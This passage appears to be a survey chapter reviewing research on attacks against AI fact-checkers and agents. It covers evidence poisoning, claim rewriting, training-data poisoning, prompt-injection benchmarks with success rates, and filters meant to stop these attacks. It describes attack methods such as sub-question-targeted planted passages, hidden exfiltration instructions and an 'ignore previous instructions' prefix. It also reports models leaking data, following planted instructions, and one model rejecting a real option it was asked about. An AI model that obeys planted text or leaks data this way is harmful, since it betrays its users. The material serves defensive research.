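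### Planting an answer to every question

A fake letter attributed to Sean Connery shows the difficulty an attacker faces. In a hypothetical attack described by He and colleagues, the attacker plants passages in which the actor's friends confirm that he wrote the letter. These passages match the claim, but they don't show where the story first appeared, and checking that exposes the hoax.

The Fact2Fiction attack imitates the fact-checker. The attacker submits the claim and reads the verdict and justification. The attacker's own language model then splits the claim into up to ten questions and plans a false answer to each, so that the answers agree with one another and contradict the reasons in the justification.

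In one example, the fact-checker rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening, because the bill affirmed people's right to grow food for themselves and trade it. The Fact2Fiction attack used this justification to plan an answer about strict registration rules for sharing and trading food, which contradicted the fact-checker's reason. An attacker who hadn't read the justification might have planted only the statement that the bill restricts gardening.

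The model also scores how much each question matters to the justification, and divides the planted passages in proportion:

$$m_k=\left[\,m\cdot\frac{w_k}{\sum_s w_s}\right]$$

Here m is the total number of passages, w_k is the score of question k, and m_k is the number of passages for that question, rounded to a whole number. Suppose an attacker has eight passages to use against the claim that the Alderwick footbridge opened in 1931. If the question about the opening date scores 5, one about the council's records scores 2 and one about the old ferry scores 1, the questions get five, two and one passages respectively. The model then writes the passages, each at most 30 words long, and puts a likely search query in front of each to help it get retrieved.

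He and colleagues tested the attack on claims from AVeriTeC's development set, using GPT-4o mini to run both the attack and the fact-checkers. For each fact-checker, they kept only the 265 to 274 claims it had correctly judged as supported or refuted. They counted an attack as successful only if it reversed the verdict. The claims had an average of 823 genuine items of evidence each, so planting 1% meant adding about eight passages and planting 8% about 66.

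| Attack and amount planted | Simple RAG | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a false claim or denying a true one, 8% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Injected instruction, 8% | 40.0% | 21.2% | 13.9% |
| PoisonedRAG, 1% | 42.4% | 33.5% | 35.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, 8% | 57.4% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| Fact2Fiction, 1% | 43.4% | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| Fact2Fiction, 8% | 65.7% | 63.6% | 59.9% |

Splitting claims protected DEFAME and InFact somewhat against PoisonedRAG, which writes all its passages for the claim as a whole, but hardly at all against Fact2Fiction. With about eight planted passages, Fact2Fiction reversed roughly the same share of verdicts in all three systems.

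At this level, Fact2Fiction reversed more of DEFAME's verdicts than PoisonedRAG did, although planted text made up a similar share of the retrieved passages (64.8% under Fact2Fiction and 65.6% under PoisonedRAG). Better retrieval therefore doesn't explain Fact2Fiction's advantage. On InFact, Fact2Fiction reversed 46.0% of the verdicts even though only 25.4% of the retrieved passages were planted. This suggests that planted text can reverse a verdict even when it is a minority of the evidence, if it answers the questions that decide the verdict.

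The injected instruction named the claim and told the model which verdict to give. It worked well against the simple system, but against DEFAME it did hardly better than merely repeating or denying the claim. The instruction made up 45.8% of the passages DEFAME retrieved, so the attack must have failed after retrieval. DEFAME summarises its search results before judging them, and that step may have removed the instruction. He and colleagues used one fixed wording and didn't tune it to the system, so their result shows only that a crude injection can fail against a fact-checker with several steps, not that false evidence is always the stronger attack.

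Some verdicts in the table might have reversed without any attack, because He and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes their answers vary. They also added the passages directly to the stored evidence, as in most of the retrieval experiments.

### Filtering out the planted passages

He and colleagues tried to stop Fact2Fiction by having the system check a paraphrase of the claim, which would match the planted text less closely. With 1% planted text, this reduced the attack's success rate only from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. Rewording the claim makes little difference because the planted text is written to match many different search queries.

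A clustering filter worked better. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their vectors and discards the more tightly packed group, on the assumption that planted passages resemble one another. The filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on DEFAME from 33.5% to 10.0%, but Fact2Fiction's only from 42.4% to 26.0%. Fact2Fiction's passages answer different questions, so they are probably more varied.

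Even that reduction overstates the benefit, because the share of DEFAME's verdicts that became wrong in any way, including a change to "not enough information", fell only from 55.8% to 47.2%. So in many cases the filter prevented a reversal but didn't restore the right answer. It may also have discarded genuine evidence.

Another common filter flags text with high perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict. This filter can catch strings of odd characters and awkwardly inserted commands. But the perplexity of Fact2Fiction's passages overlapped heavily with that of genuine evidence, so any cutoff that removed most of the planted passages would also remove many genuine ones.

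### False evidence beside true evidence

Unlike Fact2Fiction, which requires the attacker to see the fact-checker's justification, the attack in *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires no contact with the fact-checker. The attacker searches the web for evidence against the desired verdict, to stand in for the evidence the fact-checker is likely to find. One language model writes a false passage, and a second, acting as a practice fact-checker, judges the claim using both the passage and the genuine evidence. If the verdict isn't the desired one, the first model works out why and tries again, up to 50 times. The attacker then puts search queries about the claim in front of the finished passage.

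These rehearsals produce false passages that are compatible with the genuine evidence. One attack targeted the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. The practice fact-checker rejected passages that flatly denied Amsterdam's status, invented historical reforms or made pseudo-legal arguments. It accepted one that said Amsterdam was the capital under the constitution but The Hague was the capital in practice. Because the genuine evidence didn't contradict this passage, the model could accept both and still give the wrong verdict.

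Wu and colleagues took 100 claims each from the datasets FEVER, SciFact (science), Climate-FEVER (climate change) and HealthVer (health). They wrote the planted passages using GPT-4o as the practice fact-checker, then tested them on 11 models. With five planted passages for each claim, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on average when the fact-checker retrieved five passages, and 75% when it retrieved ten, at least half of which were genuine.

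GPT-4o had judged all the claims correctly before the attack, but Wu and colleagues didn't check whether the other ten models had. The averages may therefore include some claims that those models would have got wrong anyway. On the other hand, they counted a change to "not enough information" as a failed attack, although it would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to create doubt.

False evidence also worked much better than injected instructions here. When five of the ten passages were planted, GPT-4o gave the attacker's verdict on 63% of the FEVER claims if those five contained ADMIT's false evidence and on 6% if they contained instructions. Across the four datasets, ADMIT succeeded against GPT-4o 59% to 82% of the time, and instructions succeeded 5% to 11% of the time. Adding more copies of the instruction could even lower its success rate. With Llama 3.3 70B on FEVER, one copy succeeded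 39% of the time and five copies 14%, perhaps because the repetition made the attack more obvious.

A single ADMIT passage among the 5.4 million in FEVER's collection succeeded 58% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B and 44% with GPT-4o. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that search an artificial web, where several independent articles supported each true statement and usually only one supported the false one. The paper attributes the agents' errors to poor searching and comparison, since the information they needed was available.

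Models didn't always accept planted evidence. One planted passage cited a leaked ministry report to support the claim that the sea level around the island country of Tuvalu isn't rising. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the report, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned it but followed the genuine evidence.

The attack worked best where the model was already unsure. Wu and colleagues sorted a separate set of FEVER claims by GPT-4o's verdicts with and without clean evidence. When both verdicts were correct, the attack succeeded 52% of the time. When one was "supported" and the other "refuted", it succeeded 75% of the time. When both were "not enough information", it succeeded 98% of the time, replacing a cautious answer with an unjustified one. A fact-checker looking into a new rumour will often have too little information as well.

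Searching more than once didn't help either. Wu and colleagues also attacked an agent that wrote its own queries and could keep searching. The agent found at least 98% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded on 88% to 94% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Each search returned five passages, as many as the attacker had planted for each claim, which left little room for genuine evidence.

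One proposed defence is to judge each passage separately and take a majority vote, so that no single passage can decide the verdict. This raised ADMIT's success rate by an average of 21.3 percentage points. A genuine passage often settles only part of a claim, so when judged alone it results in "not enough information", while the attacker writes every planted passage to settle the whole claim. Voting by groups of similar passages reduced the attack's success but didn't stop it.

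Detectors that examine the text also did poorly. A fake-news classifier flagged 53 of 2,000 planted passages and 2 of 2,000 genuine ones. The best of a set of anomaly detectors was right 68% of the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), a detector reliably caught obvious poisoning but missed nearly all small edits to genuine documents, though each run included only 15 poisoned samples. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that filters like these fail because they rely on how a passage reads, which the attacker controls.

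### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, which are newer but no longer the latest. They gave each fact-checker three documents for each of 638 claims, then replaced one, two or all three with hostile versions. Some hostile documents were genuine texts with a decisive name, number or date changed. Others looked like official documents and contained instructions to ignore everything else and give a particular verdict.

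The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy in two designs. In the direct design, the model reads the documents and answers in one step. The other design, STEEL, assesses the evidence in stages and makes the final decision without access to the original documents.

| Design and attack | No hostile documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, changed facts | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
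| Direct, injected instructions | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| STEEL, changed facts | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| STEEL, injected instructions | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |

STEEL kept nearly the same accuracy when two of the three documents contained instructions, but it was more vulnerable to changed facts than the direct design. Keeping documents away from the final decision can stop a command from reaching it, but the decision still depends on facts from those documents, so an altered date or number will reach it too.

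These results also show that false evidence isn't always the stronger attack. In the direct design, two hostile documents did far more damage when they contained instructions than when they contained changed facts. The instructions in this test were disguised as official documents, so the model may have treated them partly as evidence.

Accuracy was low even without an attack because Wang and colleagues used six labels, and answering "false" for a claim labelled "mostly false" counted as an error. They also supplied the documents directly, so the experiment did not test retrieval.

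Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared planted instructions with planted evidence on 13 recent models. They measured recommendations instead of verdicts, using 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law or consumer technology. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular product or service. The researchers replaced either the top search result or the top three with planted ones.

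| What the attacker planted | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on a page | 0.3% |
| Hidden false statements on a page | 2.4% |
| A false search snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three different sources that agreed | 24.8% |
| A supposed authority and two sources citing it | 37.2% |

Chen and colleagues hid their instructions in one of ten search results, and the instructions almost always failed. The instructions that severely reduced GPT-5.4's performance in the direct design were openly visible in two of only three documents. These differences may explain why the results seem to conflict. Neither team tuned its instructions to the model. A low success rate for one kind of injection is therefore weak evidence about other kinds.

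Apparent agreement among several sources was much more effective. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the attack with seemingly independent sources succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. The model seems to have given weight to the variety of sources without establishing that they were independent. A fake news story, a fake institute and a fake forum post could therefore mislead a fact-checker more than three copies of the same page.

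The attack's overall success rate ranged from zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. Claude often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. But in a separate test with no planted material, Claude rejected OpenClaw, a real software agent, or its add-ons as an option in eight of ten questions about the add-ons. A fact-checker with the same habit might resist planted evidence but also reject true claims about unfamiliar subjects.

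Chen and colleagues also tried prompting the model to scrutinise and compare its sources. This lowered the attack's success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% with Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

### False evidence in training data

An attacker could also corrupt the evidence used to train a fact-checker. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) added five false sentences for each training claim to the collection that supplied the training evidence, then tested the trained fact-checker on other claims with clean evidence. Their results therefore don't show what happens when a fact-checker finds a planted page while checking a claim.

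The fact-checker was DeBERTa, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a claim and its evidence. Qazi and colleagues used two sets of political and news claims, LIAR-RAW with six labels and RAWFC with three. The false sentences made up 7.4% of the training evidence for LIAR-RAW and 3.1% for RAWFC. In the worst case, on LIAR-RAW, macro-F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative drop of 46.9%. That was a single training run, but the average drop over five runs was also about half. The classifier probably learned wrong associations between evidence and labels, because in training the correct label often came with sentences supporting a different one. On RAWFC, the average drop over five runs was only about 7%.

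Qazi and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey that catalogued 53 attacks on fact-checking and found defences for fewer than a quarter of them. Their own defence, GLAD, filters the retrieved sentences before the classifier reads them. It assumes that genuine sentences about a claim resemble one another and that planted ones stand out. For each sentence, it calculates the average similarity to the others:

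$$\operatorname{coh}(e_i)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

Here e_i is the sentence, v_i is its vector and k is the number of retrieved sentences. If a sentence has similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to three others, its coherence is 0.7. GLAD treats sentences with lower coherence as more suspicious. It then groups the sentences by shared words and computes a second suspicion score, which is higher for sentences that are far from the largest group or in a small group. It weights the two scores equally and keeps the 10 least suspicious of 20 sentences.

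GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences. Since it discards half of all the sentences, choosing at random would remove about 50%. The score for shared words alone caught only 17% to 27%, which is worse than random, but combining it with the similarity score improved the results. On LIAR-RAW, with one of the two embedding models, macro-F1 was 0.271 with clean training evidence, 0.140 with contaminated evidence and 0.236 with GLAD. GLAD therefore recovered about 73% of the loss with this model and 80% with the other. Applying it to clean evidence made almost no difference to accuracy.

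Qazi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about GLAD. Such an attacker could copy the vocabulary of genuine evidence, or plant enough text to make up most of the retrieved passages, so that the genuine ones stood out instead. When He and colleagues planted 8% against DEFAME, 95.1% of the passages it retrieved came from the attacker. The clustering filter used against Fact2Fiction makes nearly the opposite assumption to GLAD's, that planted passages resemble one another most. Each filter can work against some attacks, but a defender doesn't know in advance which assumption will hold.

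Having a language model check the passages for consistency may catch more attacks. When Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, added such a check to a question-answering system, the success rate of an attacker who tried to evade the filter fell from 32.0% to 15.0%, but each question took 16 to 19 seconds longer.

### Changing only the claim

Someone who posts a false claim controls its wording, so they may be able to get it past a fact-checker without planting false evidence. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can use rare synonyms or roundabout names to disrupt the search, add hedges or double negatives to confuse the model's reasoning, or replace a name with a description that takes another search to resolve. For instance, "the Alderwick footbridge opened in 1931" could become "it is not untrue that the crossing which replaced Alderwick's ferry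 opened the year after 1930".

A language model tries these changes on a substitute fact-checker and keeps revising the claim until the verdict is wrong. Other checks are meant to keep the claim's meaning the same. Ou and colleagues then tested the rewritten claims on other systems. On 1,642 claims, about half of them true, DEFAME's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%, which is little better than guessing. HiSS's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.9%, and LEMMA's from 66.1% to 51.1%. Simple changes to characters or spelling reduced accuracy less.

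*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which one model rewrites a claim and another uses the record of failed attempts to improve the first model's instructions. The attacker can query the real fact-checker but sees only "true" or "false" and has ten tries per claim. The attack cost about 30 to 50 cents per claim. It succeeded 40.3% of the time against Verifact and 30.4% against ICL, two systems that search the web and use language models, and 20.0% against Perplexity's search model.

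The attack succeeded 97.0% of the time against ClaimBuster, an older system that looks for matching words. When the wording changed, ClaimBuster often returned a result of insufficient information, which the researchers counted as an error. The high rate therefore partly reflects failures to find a match rather than false claims being accepted as true.

The hardest part of these experiments is deciding whether a rewritten claim still means the same thing. Successful rewrites in Bethany and colleagues' test often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". If a claim such as "the bridge opened in 1913" is false, "the bridge reportedly opened in 1913" could still be true because someone had reported it, so a fact-checker that changes its verdict may be right. The researchers used two similarity measures and a language model to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, and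 set the cutoffs with the help of three people who judged 200 pairs of claims. Their agreement about meaning scored 0.61, where 1 is perfect, and the pairs didn't come from the attacks.

When Ou and colleagues switched off the check on meaning during the search for rewrites, 43.3% of the rewritten claims changed the verdict, but only 23.1% both changed it and passed the final checks. Nearly half of the apparent successes were therefore invalid. *AtomEval* (2026) points out that other studies of rewriting can also inflate their success rates by counting rewrites that no longer make the original false claim.

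Rewording can also make a claim more persuasive. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) applied 15 persuasion techniques to claims from FEVER and a related dataset, FEVEROUS. This rewording substantially reduced the quality of the evidence the fact-checking systems found and the accuracy of their verdicts.

Because the attacker changes only a claim's wording, a fact-checker can try to undo the change. Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o restate each claim in simple language before checking it. This reduced the attack's success rate from 30.4% to 10.6% on ICL, from 40.3% to 20.8% on Verifact and from 20.0% to 10.4% on Perplexity. They designed this defence after studying the rewrites that had succeeded, so it may be less effective against other kinds of rewrites. Ou and colleagues suggested checking the search queries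 for errors and training models on rewritten claims, but did not test either idea.

Rewording a claim helps an attacker only if the fact-checker receives the attacker's wording. A reader who tags a chatbot under a misleading post probably passes that wording on, but one who asks about the rumour in their own words does not. Planted evidence can affect the answers both readers get.

### Whether explanations help attackers

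Fact2Fiction uses the justifications that fact-checkers publish to plan its attack, which He and colleagues call a trade-off between transparency and security. They measured how much the justifications help by removing parts of the attack. At a 1% planting rate, the full attack succeeded 42.4% of the time on DEFAME and 46.0% on InFact. Success fell to 34.6% and 33.6% when the attack divided the planted passages equally among the questions instead of favouring those that mattered to the justification. It fell only to 40.9% and 43.4% when the attack planned its false answers without the justification. The attacker therefore gained more from learning which questions mattered than from learning what to contradict.

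The advantage shrank as the attacker planted more passages. At 8%, dividing them equally lowered success by only three to four percentage points, because there were enough to cover every question. Hiding justifications would therefore mainly hinder attackers who can plant very little. He et al. did not report a version of the attack that ignored the justification for both purposes, so the full effect of hiding it could be larger.

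A fact-checker that gave no reasons would still be open to other attacks. ADMIT's attacker guesses the opposing evidence by searching the web, and Bethany and colleagues' attacker needs only the verdict. Withholding reasons would also remove readers' best means of noticing a mistake. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, o1-mini gave the attacker's verdict of "refuted", but its justification contradicted that verdict by rejecting the planted passage and agreeing with the genuine evidence.

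## Benchmarks that plant fixed instructions in an agent's tools and documents

A planted page can mislead a fact-checker into giving a wrong verdict, but an agent with access to a mailbox or bank account can also act on a planted instruction. Researchers measure this risk with benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that anyone can run on different models. In each case, an agent working for a user comes across an instruction that someone else wrote.

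### How a test case works

For the Alderwick assistant, for example, the user task is to check when the footbridge opened and email the answer to a colleague. The injection task is what the attacker wants, such as forwarding the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. The injection point is where the attacker's text is placed, here a comment below the council's page about the bridge. After the run, an automatic check of the outbox shows whether the colleague received the right date and whether anything went to the outside address.

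Researchers usually report three numbers. Utility without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody has planted anything. For the other two, they pair user tasks with injection tasks and run the agent on every pair:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the attacker's goal is met}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{utility under attack}=\frac{\text{pairs with the user's task done and no harmful side effects}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

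Suppose a benchmark has 20 user tasks and five injection tasks, which make 100 pairs. Without an attack, the agent completes 15 of the 20 user tasks, so its utility is 75%. Under attack, it does what the attacker wants in 10 pairs and completes the user's task without harm in 60. The attack success rate is then 10% and utility under attack is 60%. In the other 30 pairs, neither the user nor the attacker gets what they want. The attack causes some of those failures, but others would have happened without it.

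### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for agents with tools. It combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. GPT-4 drafted the attacker instructions, but about 30% lacked a detail that the tool required. The researchers added these details by hand, because an agent that stopped to ask for one would have seemed to resist the attack.

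Each InjecAgent case assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and received the planted text, and tests only what the agent does next. If the attacker wants data, GPT-4 makes up the data that a real tool would return, and the attack succeeds only if the agent also emails it to the attacker. An agent based on GPT-4 followed 24% of the planted instructions. The rate rose to 47% when the instructions began with a standard line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The same line lowered Claude 2's rate from 11% to 3%, perhaps because it made the attack more obvious. These rates exclude responses in the wrong format.

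*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole tasks in four simulated settings: an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent chooses which tools to call, and its calls can change the stored data. Software inspects the data and the agent's answer to decide whether the user or the attacker succeeded. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. Pairing each of the office's 40 user tasks with each of its six injection tasks gives 240 pairs, and the four settings together have 629 pairs.

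The main attack was a message written as if it came from the user, with a request that the agent do the attacker's task first. The table shows five of the ten models tested.

| Model | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
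| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

A model can have a low attack success rate because it is too weak to carry out the attacks. Command R+ had the lowest rate here, but it failed at three quarters of the ordinary tasks, so it probably couldn't have done many of the attacker's tasks either. Claude 3 Opus is better evidence of resistance, because it was almost as useful as GPT-4o and followed far fewer planted instructions. Giving an agent the attacker's tasks openly, as if the user wanted them done, shows whether it can do them. AgentDojo includes this test, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as a baseline for what is achievable.

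GPT-4o's results also varied greatly by task. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. One travel task never succeeded. It required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one of the two.

The wording of the attack mattered just as much. One wording succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time, while three others succeeded only 4% to 6% of the time. Picking the best of the four for each pair raised the rate to 57.6%. A benchmark that uses a single wording can therefore make a vulnerable model look safe.

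All these models are obsolete, but AgentDojo is still in use. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes running 13 models from six providers on it.

### LivePI: an agent with real accounts

Because simulated mailboxes may behave differently from real ones, *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) installed the agent OpenClaw on a rented server and gave it working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The agent could also browse the web, read local files, download code and spend a small balance of the cryptocurrency Solana.

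The attacker has five possible goals:

- Find details of cryptocurrency wallets and email them out.
- Turn off the firewall and automatic security updates.
- Download and run a script.
- Send a summary of the user's private email to a stranger.
- Transfer cryptocurrency.

The planted instructions arrive through seven channels. Three of these are an email, a to-do file on the server and a public web page on the code-sharing service Gist. For each of the three, Zhao and colleagues combined every goal with ten techniques, making 50 cases per channel. One technique puts the harmful request at the end of an ordinary checklist, and another invents a history of approvals. In each of the three group chats, the attacker posts one message to the agent for each goal. Four more cases hide the harmful behaviour in code that the agent downloads or installs, bringing the total to 169.

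Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.3 to judge whether the planted text had influenced the agent and whether the attacker's goal was met. They also checked the results directly where they could, for instance by looking at sent emails, transactions and security settings.

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
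| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Downloaded code | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks always worked, probably because of a fault in OpenClaw rather than in the models. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw added group members' messages to the context with the user role marker, while it marked tool results as tool results. A model trained to obey its user was therefore unlikely to refuse. Any group member could carry out the attack, even without permission to message the agent privately. Switching models wouldn't fix this fault, but labelling the messages correctly might help.

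The email, local file and web page tests used the same goals and techniques, so the differences between those rows come from the channel. GPT-5.3-Codex followed none of the instructions on the web page but a third of those in the local file, possibly because a to-do file on the user's own machine looks like something the user wrote.

The totals depend heavily on how many cases each channel has. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Without the chats, its attack success rate would be 1.9%, compared with 8.4% for Kimi K2.5 and between 20% and 23% for the other three models. Downloaded code might be as dangerous as group chats, but four cases are too few for a reliable rate. The results also don't include repeated runs, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

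### Leaks through web addresses and tool calls

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that could search a company's internal documents and open web pages, and so met all three conditions for data theft. When the user asked for a summary of a blog post, the agent also read white text on the page's white background. This text contained instructions to look up a secret code in the company's documents, put the code into a web address on the attacker's server and open that address.

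The researchers wrote 89 versions of the instruction and tried each in 12 forms, for a total of 1,068 attempts per model. Grok 4 leaked the code in 72.4% of attempts, Qwen3 235B in 28.3% and Llama 4 Maverick in 10.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano never did. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Disguising the instruction usually made it less effective, and versions written in binary never worked, apparently because no model could decode them.

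Amazon's Nova Micro and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, both lightweight models, also leaked nothing, but they may have been unable to carry out the attack rather than resisted it. Rall and colleagues did not report whether each model could complete the same steps for a legitimate user. They also sent the agent straight to the hostile page, so the attacker did not have to get it into search results.

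An attacker can also obtain private data without giving the agent a new task. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models to prepare a tool call for a product offer. The context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In most sessions it also included an attacker's memo claiming that the offer had to contain these details. The researchers counted a leak if the model copied any of these details into the tool call.

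They gave each of five models 24 sessions, combining six levels of pressure from the attacker with four levels of privacy policy. Half of the 120 sessions leaked, but that figure includes sessions in which the model had no privacy rule to follow:

| Privacy policy shown to the model | Sessions with a leak, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 |
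| The same ban, with priority over any memo | 8 |

Stricter policies reduced leaks, though not equally for every model. Under the strictest policy, two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Each model had only six sessions at each policy level, too few to show which developer's models are safer.

Across all four policies, leak rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is probably too low, because the scoring software could read the tool call's details in only 14 of the model's 24 responses and counted the others as safe. Counting only the readable responses gives a rate of 36%. Dong and colleagues recorded the proposed tool calls without carrying them out, so no data left the test computer. In a working product, other software might have blocked the calls.

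### Results for newer models

Some newer models follow very few planted instructions. Anthropic, the security company Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States developed a benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Claude Opus 5 followed 0.2% of the instructions in single attempts, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. The 15-attempt rate is more relevant when an attacker can easily publish many pages. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, another of its 2026 models, as its most robust so far on this benchmark.

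Some models that developers use have higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview followed planted instructions in 41.9% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4%. Haiku's utility fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% under attack, so planted text often disrupted its work even when Haiku didn't do what the attacker wanted. An attacker could use such disruption to stop a fact-checker from reaching a verdict.

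Models can be meaningfully compared only within one benchmark, and only if the surrounding software stays the same. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from two benchmarks with different tasks, channels and attacks, and much of Opus 4.6's rate in LivePI came from OpenClaw's mislabelled chat messages. The figures therefore don't show that Opus 5 is 50 times safer than Opus 4.6.

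### Errors in the automatic check

A fault in the test software can affect the results more than the choice of model. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that one scoring method counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. But an agent may use an email tool because its user asked it to. The success rate was 21.7% with this method and 1.2% when the researchers also checked the details of each call, such as the recipient.

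Another fault removed 91% of the planted texts before the agent could read them, but those runs were still counted as attacks, which makes an agent look safer than it is. After the researchers corrected these and two other faults, one model's attack success rate fell from 62.8% to zero. The model had read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it.

Using a language model as a judge can also change the results. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average according to a judge, but in 15.4% according to a fixed rule. The gap was larger for utility. Without any attack, GPT-4o mini completed 77.5% of the user tasks according to the judge but only 37.5% according to automated tests.

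Checking for forbidden actions misses harm that comes from advice. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let sellers plant instructions in material about their own products, which a GPT-5 assistant read while advising simulated users. Compared with neutral material, the instructions raised the share of users who accepted the seller's product by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the setting. A check for unauthorised tool calls would have found nothing wrong, because the assistant only had to make a recommendation.

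### The limits of fixed attacks

Fixed attacks allow fair comparisons because every model faces the same instructions, and other researchers can repeat the test. However, they become less informative as models improve. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced an older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models rarely failed it anymore.

Published attacks can also end up in training data. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) combines 820 attack texts from six published benchmarks and datasets, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo, in one open-source toolkit. A model trained on such texts might recognise their wording but still follow a new instruction. Attacks can still work after publication, though. Several of the wordings that worked best for Rall and colleagues had been public since at least 2023.

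A more serious gap is that many benchmarks use injection tasks unrelated to the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An attacker could try to make the model print an irrelevant word or give the starting time as 11 a.m. A model may reject the first instruction because it obviously abandons the task, yet follow the second.

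The researchers tested seven models on language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, with three attempts per task. Against every model, attacks that aimed for a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded more often than attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal, by 9 to 36 percentage points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, attacks with an unrelated goal succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and those aiming for a plausible wrong answer on 36.7%. This matters for fact-checkers because an attacker is more likely to want a wrong date in the verdict than an irrelevant word.

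*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) presents 90 similar cases, in which the planted text interferes with a decision that the user's task requires. Restricting the agent's tools lowered attack success only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because these attacks generally work through tools that the task needs.

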